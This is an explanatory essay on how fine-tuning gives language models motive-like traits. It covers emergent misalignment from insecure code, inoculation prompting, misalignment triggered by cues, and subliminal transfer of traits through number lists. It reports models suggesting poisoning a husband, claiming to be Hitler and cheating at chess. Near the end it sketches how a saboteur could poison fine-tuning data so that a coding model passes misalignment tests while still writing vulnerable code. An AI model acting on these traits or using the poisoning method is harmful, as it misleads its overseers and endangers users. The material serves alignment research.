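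An observer who knows the driver's minimum reward can use it as evidence, because it works like a declared bound on her skill. As long as the minimum is correct, the feasible reward set contains her true reward, whatever decoy she pursues. If the minimum lets her give up 0.7 in reward and she takes North only 30% of the time, North could be better by up to 1, or South by up to 2.3. The observer can't tell which road she prefers, but it hasn't drawn a false conclusion.

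The minimum may come from the job rather than from anything the agent declares. A cash truck must deliver by a certain hour, and a ranger may have to check every herd once a week. If half the rangers are ill and the rest must still check every herd, they have little time left to patrol empty valleys. Poachers who could recognize such weeks would learn more from them than from months of ordinary patrols.

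## Language models that learn a motive along with the behavior

Behavior cloning doesn't involve inferring a goal, unlike the methods used by the observers that rangers and radars try to mislead. A language model trained by behavior cloning can still pick up something like a motive along with the behavior.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a smaller set of example answers, is behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the answers. Training minimizes

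−Σ ln π(next token | text so far), summed over all the tokens in the answers.

A policy cloned from the drivers' trips is trained only on those trips, whereas a language model has already learned to predict text by a vast range of authors, including experts, swindlers and fictional villains. Training it on examples of one narrow behavior can therefore change how it behaves in other situations.

### Insecure code and its controls

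In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a change, which they called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they collected 6,000 requests such as "Write a function that copies a file", each with an answer that contained an unlabeled security flaw. They fine-tuned several models on this data, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then asked questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, one model suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

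The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers fixed the larger set in advance but chose the eight questions afterwards, because the answers were interesting. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code.

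The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 different examples had little effect. It also describes two controls:

| Request | Answer | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding task | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| The same coding task | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The last control matters most here because it keeps the answers from the first row and changes only the request, and with it the apparent motive for writing flawed code. The code alone therefore can't explain the difference.

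Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than the jailbroken model, yet gave malicious answers to harmless questions more often, which suggests that it had not simply become more obedient.

### What kind of author writes this?

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the kind of author the model imitates. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who secretly puts security holes into another person's program is probably not a helpful assistant, so training on such answers would favor less trustworthy characters, who also give bad advice on unrelated subjects such as marriage.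 OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) supports this account by identifying a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model that controls the effect.

The example of the two roads shows why the request could matter so much. If one driver in ten is hostile, a single foggy trip by South raises the probability that its driver is hostile from 10% to 48%, and six such trips raise it above 99.99%. But if a passenger asked for South each time, an honest driver would have taken it too, so the probability stays at 10%. A request for insecure code to show a class would explain the flawed answer in the same way. Training could have a similar result even if the model doesn't perform this calculation.

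### Context that absorbs the trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that depends less on the author. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did not teach the model to use Spanish without it.

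The simplified model of the marked camera images shows how this could work, with the instruction in place of the mark:

log-odds of showing the trait = b + c × (1 if the instruction is present, otherwise 0).

Each training example that shows the trait raises b in proportion to 1 − P(trait), which measures how surprising the example is. Suppose b starts at −5 and the instruction adds 8. Without the instruction, the trait has a probability of 0.7%, so each example pushes b up by an amount proportional to 0.99. With the instruction, the probability is 95%, so the push is proportional to only 0.05. Training with the instruction therefore hardly changes the model's default behavior, but the model can still show the trait when given the instruction again.

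Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks, and from statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in the last dataset is harmful, so a simple account based on evil authors does not easily explain that result. An instruction that described subtly flawed code also worked, but a nearly identical one that left out the flaws did not, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

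In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish responses with the prompt "You are Bob." This reduced how often the model spoke Spanish when the prompt was absent, about as well as training with a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

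Tan and colleagues themselves suggest that their instruction "explains away" malign intent, so the two explanations overlap. They differ most clearly on what the educational data taught. Mentioning a class later should bring the trait back if the requests absorbed it, but should do no harm if they only showed that the author meant well. When Tan and colleagues told the educational models, "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small share of their answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. The original model gave no such answers under the same prompt, so the result favors absorption.

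The educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational requests. The simplest version of absorption has trouble explaining this, since a request for flawed code makes the flaws unsurprising and should have absorbed that habit too. Perhaps the coding tasks in the test were similar enough to the training data to act as a cue. This is consistent with the finding that models trained with the "malicious" instruction wrote insecure code less often on coding problems from other sources.

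### Replications and a rebuttal

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a drop in alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. The effect is real, but many models don't show it, and how often it appears depends partly on the questions asked and the threshold for counting it. Tan and colleagues, for instance, found it in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

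Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. However, an early-stopped Qwen model still behaved like the fully trained one when given adversarial prompts.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model acquires a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing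 only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

They also tested whether different datasets produce the same internal change. Removing a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, misalignment rose to 15.3%.

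These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single change makes the model evil in every context. An instruction to act evil applies to every question, so it gives no reason to expect worse answers on questions similar to those in a particular dataset. The results don't rule out a persona that appears only in some contexts.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment and found that these methods often confine it to certain contexts. In one experiment, they trained a model on recipes that contained poison if and only if they contained fish. The model answered ordinary questions well but sometimes gave malicious answers to questions about fishing or the sea, even ones unrelated to food. The recipes have the same structure as the trips of the hostile drivers, who behaved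 well in clear weather and badly in fog.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers on ordinary questions and on versions with a cue from the training data.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions | Fish or the sea |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Code template |
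| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Code template |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% | Code template |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | Teaching materials |

Training on harmless chats after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, though some of the effect remained. The educational result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue. These cues were side effects of the training data, unlike the planted marks that made a cloned car accelerate. A company that doesn't know what was wrong with its data would have trouble guessing the cues.

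Inoculation prompting can also leave cues that trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The biographical questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a question asked for that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the model then called itself Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but nearly always with it. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model call itself Hitler.

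Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction still in place. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B instead.

| Instruction during the test | Trained on its own answers | Trained on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
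| Exactly as in training | 11.6% misaligned | 21.6% misaligned |
| Reworded to ask for obvious or right answers | None observed | Some |

The misalignment therefore disappeared only under the reworded instructions. In a similar experiment, training each model on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. For these two models, misalignment under a cue increased as the model assigned lower probability to the training answers, as the surprise account predicts.

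Written reasoning may help as well. Under the exact instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when its training data included the reasoning behind each wrong answer, and 6.3% of the time when the researchers removed that reasoning. This matters because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own reasoning and answers. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment, but tested without the training instruction.

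### Traits in unrelated data

Sometimes the training examples contain no visible sign of the trait. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model's output on an unrelated subject. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect by telling GPT-4.1 to love owls and having it write roughly 30,000 lists of numbers. A copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the lists named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%.

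Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theory explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output depends on each weight. One small training step on the squared difference moves the student's weights by η × JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

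Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student can't move away from the teacher, whether the inputs are about owls or numbers. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their matrices differ and the overlap can be negative. Even when the overlap is positive, the student may move too little to show the trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require shared initialization (the same starting weights). They used lists of numbers to pass animal preferences between small Pythia models, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. Their result contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that shared initialization is necessary.

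| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly helped when students learned from the teacher's written numbers, but pairs with the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

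The signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Students can pick up more complex behavior this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned only from the teacher's probabilities for number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, a student learned from the number sequences of a teacher that cheated at chess. No reviewer could find the cheating by reading the numbers, but the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

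Training a student model on its own answers does not protect it from misalignment if a misaligned teacher evaluates those answers. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment passed more strongly from teacher to student when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token than when the student copied the teacher's text.

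The owl experiments are less clear evidence that a motive transfers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student might acquire only the concept of an owl, not the teacher's liking for it. Tan and colleagues' results fit this suspicion, since adding "You hate owls" to the training data blocked the effect, while an instruction to love birds did not. The student may just have become more likely to produce the word "owl".

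### Apparent and real motives

The educational control shows that a language model can learn something about the apparent purpose of its examples, even though it is trained only to predict the next token. The same researchers assembled both datasets to study the model, so the real purpose was the same and only the purpose stated or implied in the text differed.

A saboteur who wants a company's coding model to produce vulnerable software could contribute insecure programs to the fine-tuning data and attach a request from a teacher to each one. The fine-tuned model might pass a test for malicious opinions and still write insecure code, as Tan and colleagues' educational models did. The company would therefore have to test the code itself.

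The experiments also give little reason to think that the models understand intent as a person would. A person who knew why someone wrote insecure code would not become more malicious on hearing "You write secure code", yet that prompt brought out misalignment in Tan and colleagues' inoculated models. It also shouldn't matter much whether a training instruction describes the assistant as "evil" or "malicious", but "malicious" was much better at keeping misalignment from appearing once the instruction was removed.

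When asked to rate itself out of 100, Betley and colleagues' model gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment, according to Quanta Magazine. These ratings fit its behavior, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model describes itself as well as how it behaves. But a model can describe itself accurately without understanding why the demonstrator wrote bad code.

A more direct test would use requests whose stated purpose is clearly false, such as a "teacher" who wants the flawed code installed on a hospital's live server. If training on these examples caused as much misalignment as the original insecure code, the model would be responding to more than the word "teacher". If it caused as little as the ordinary educational requests, even a saboteur's thin excuse would be enough to limit the misalignment.
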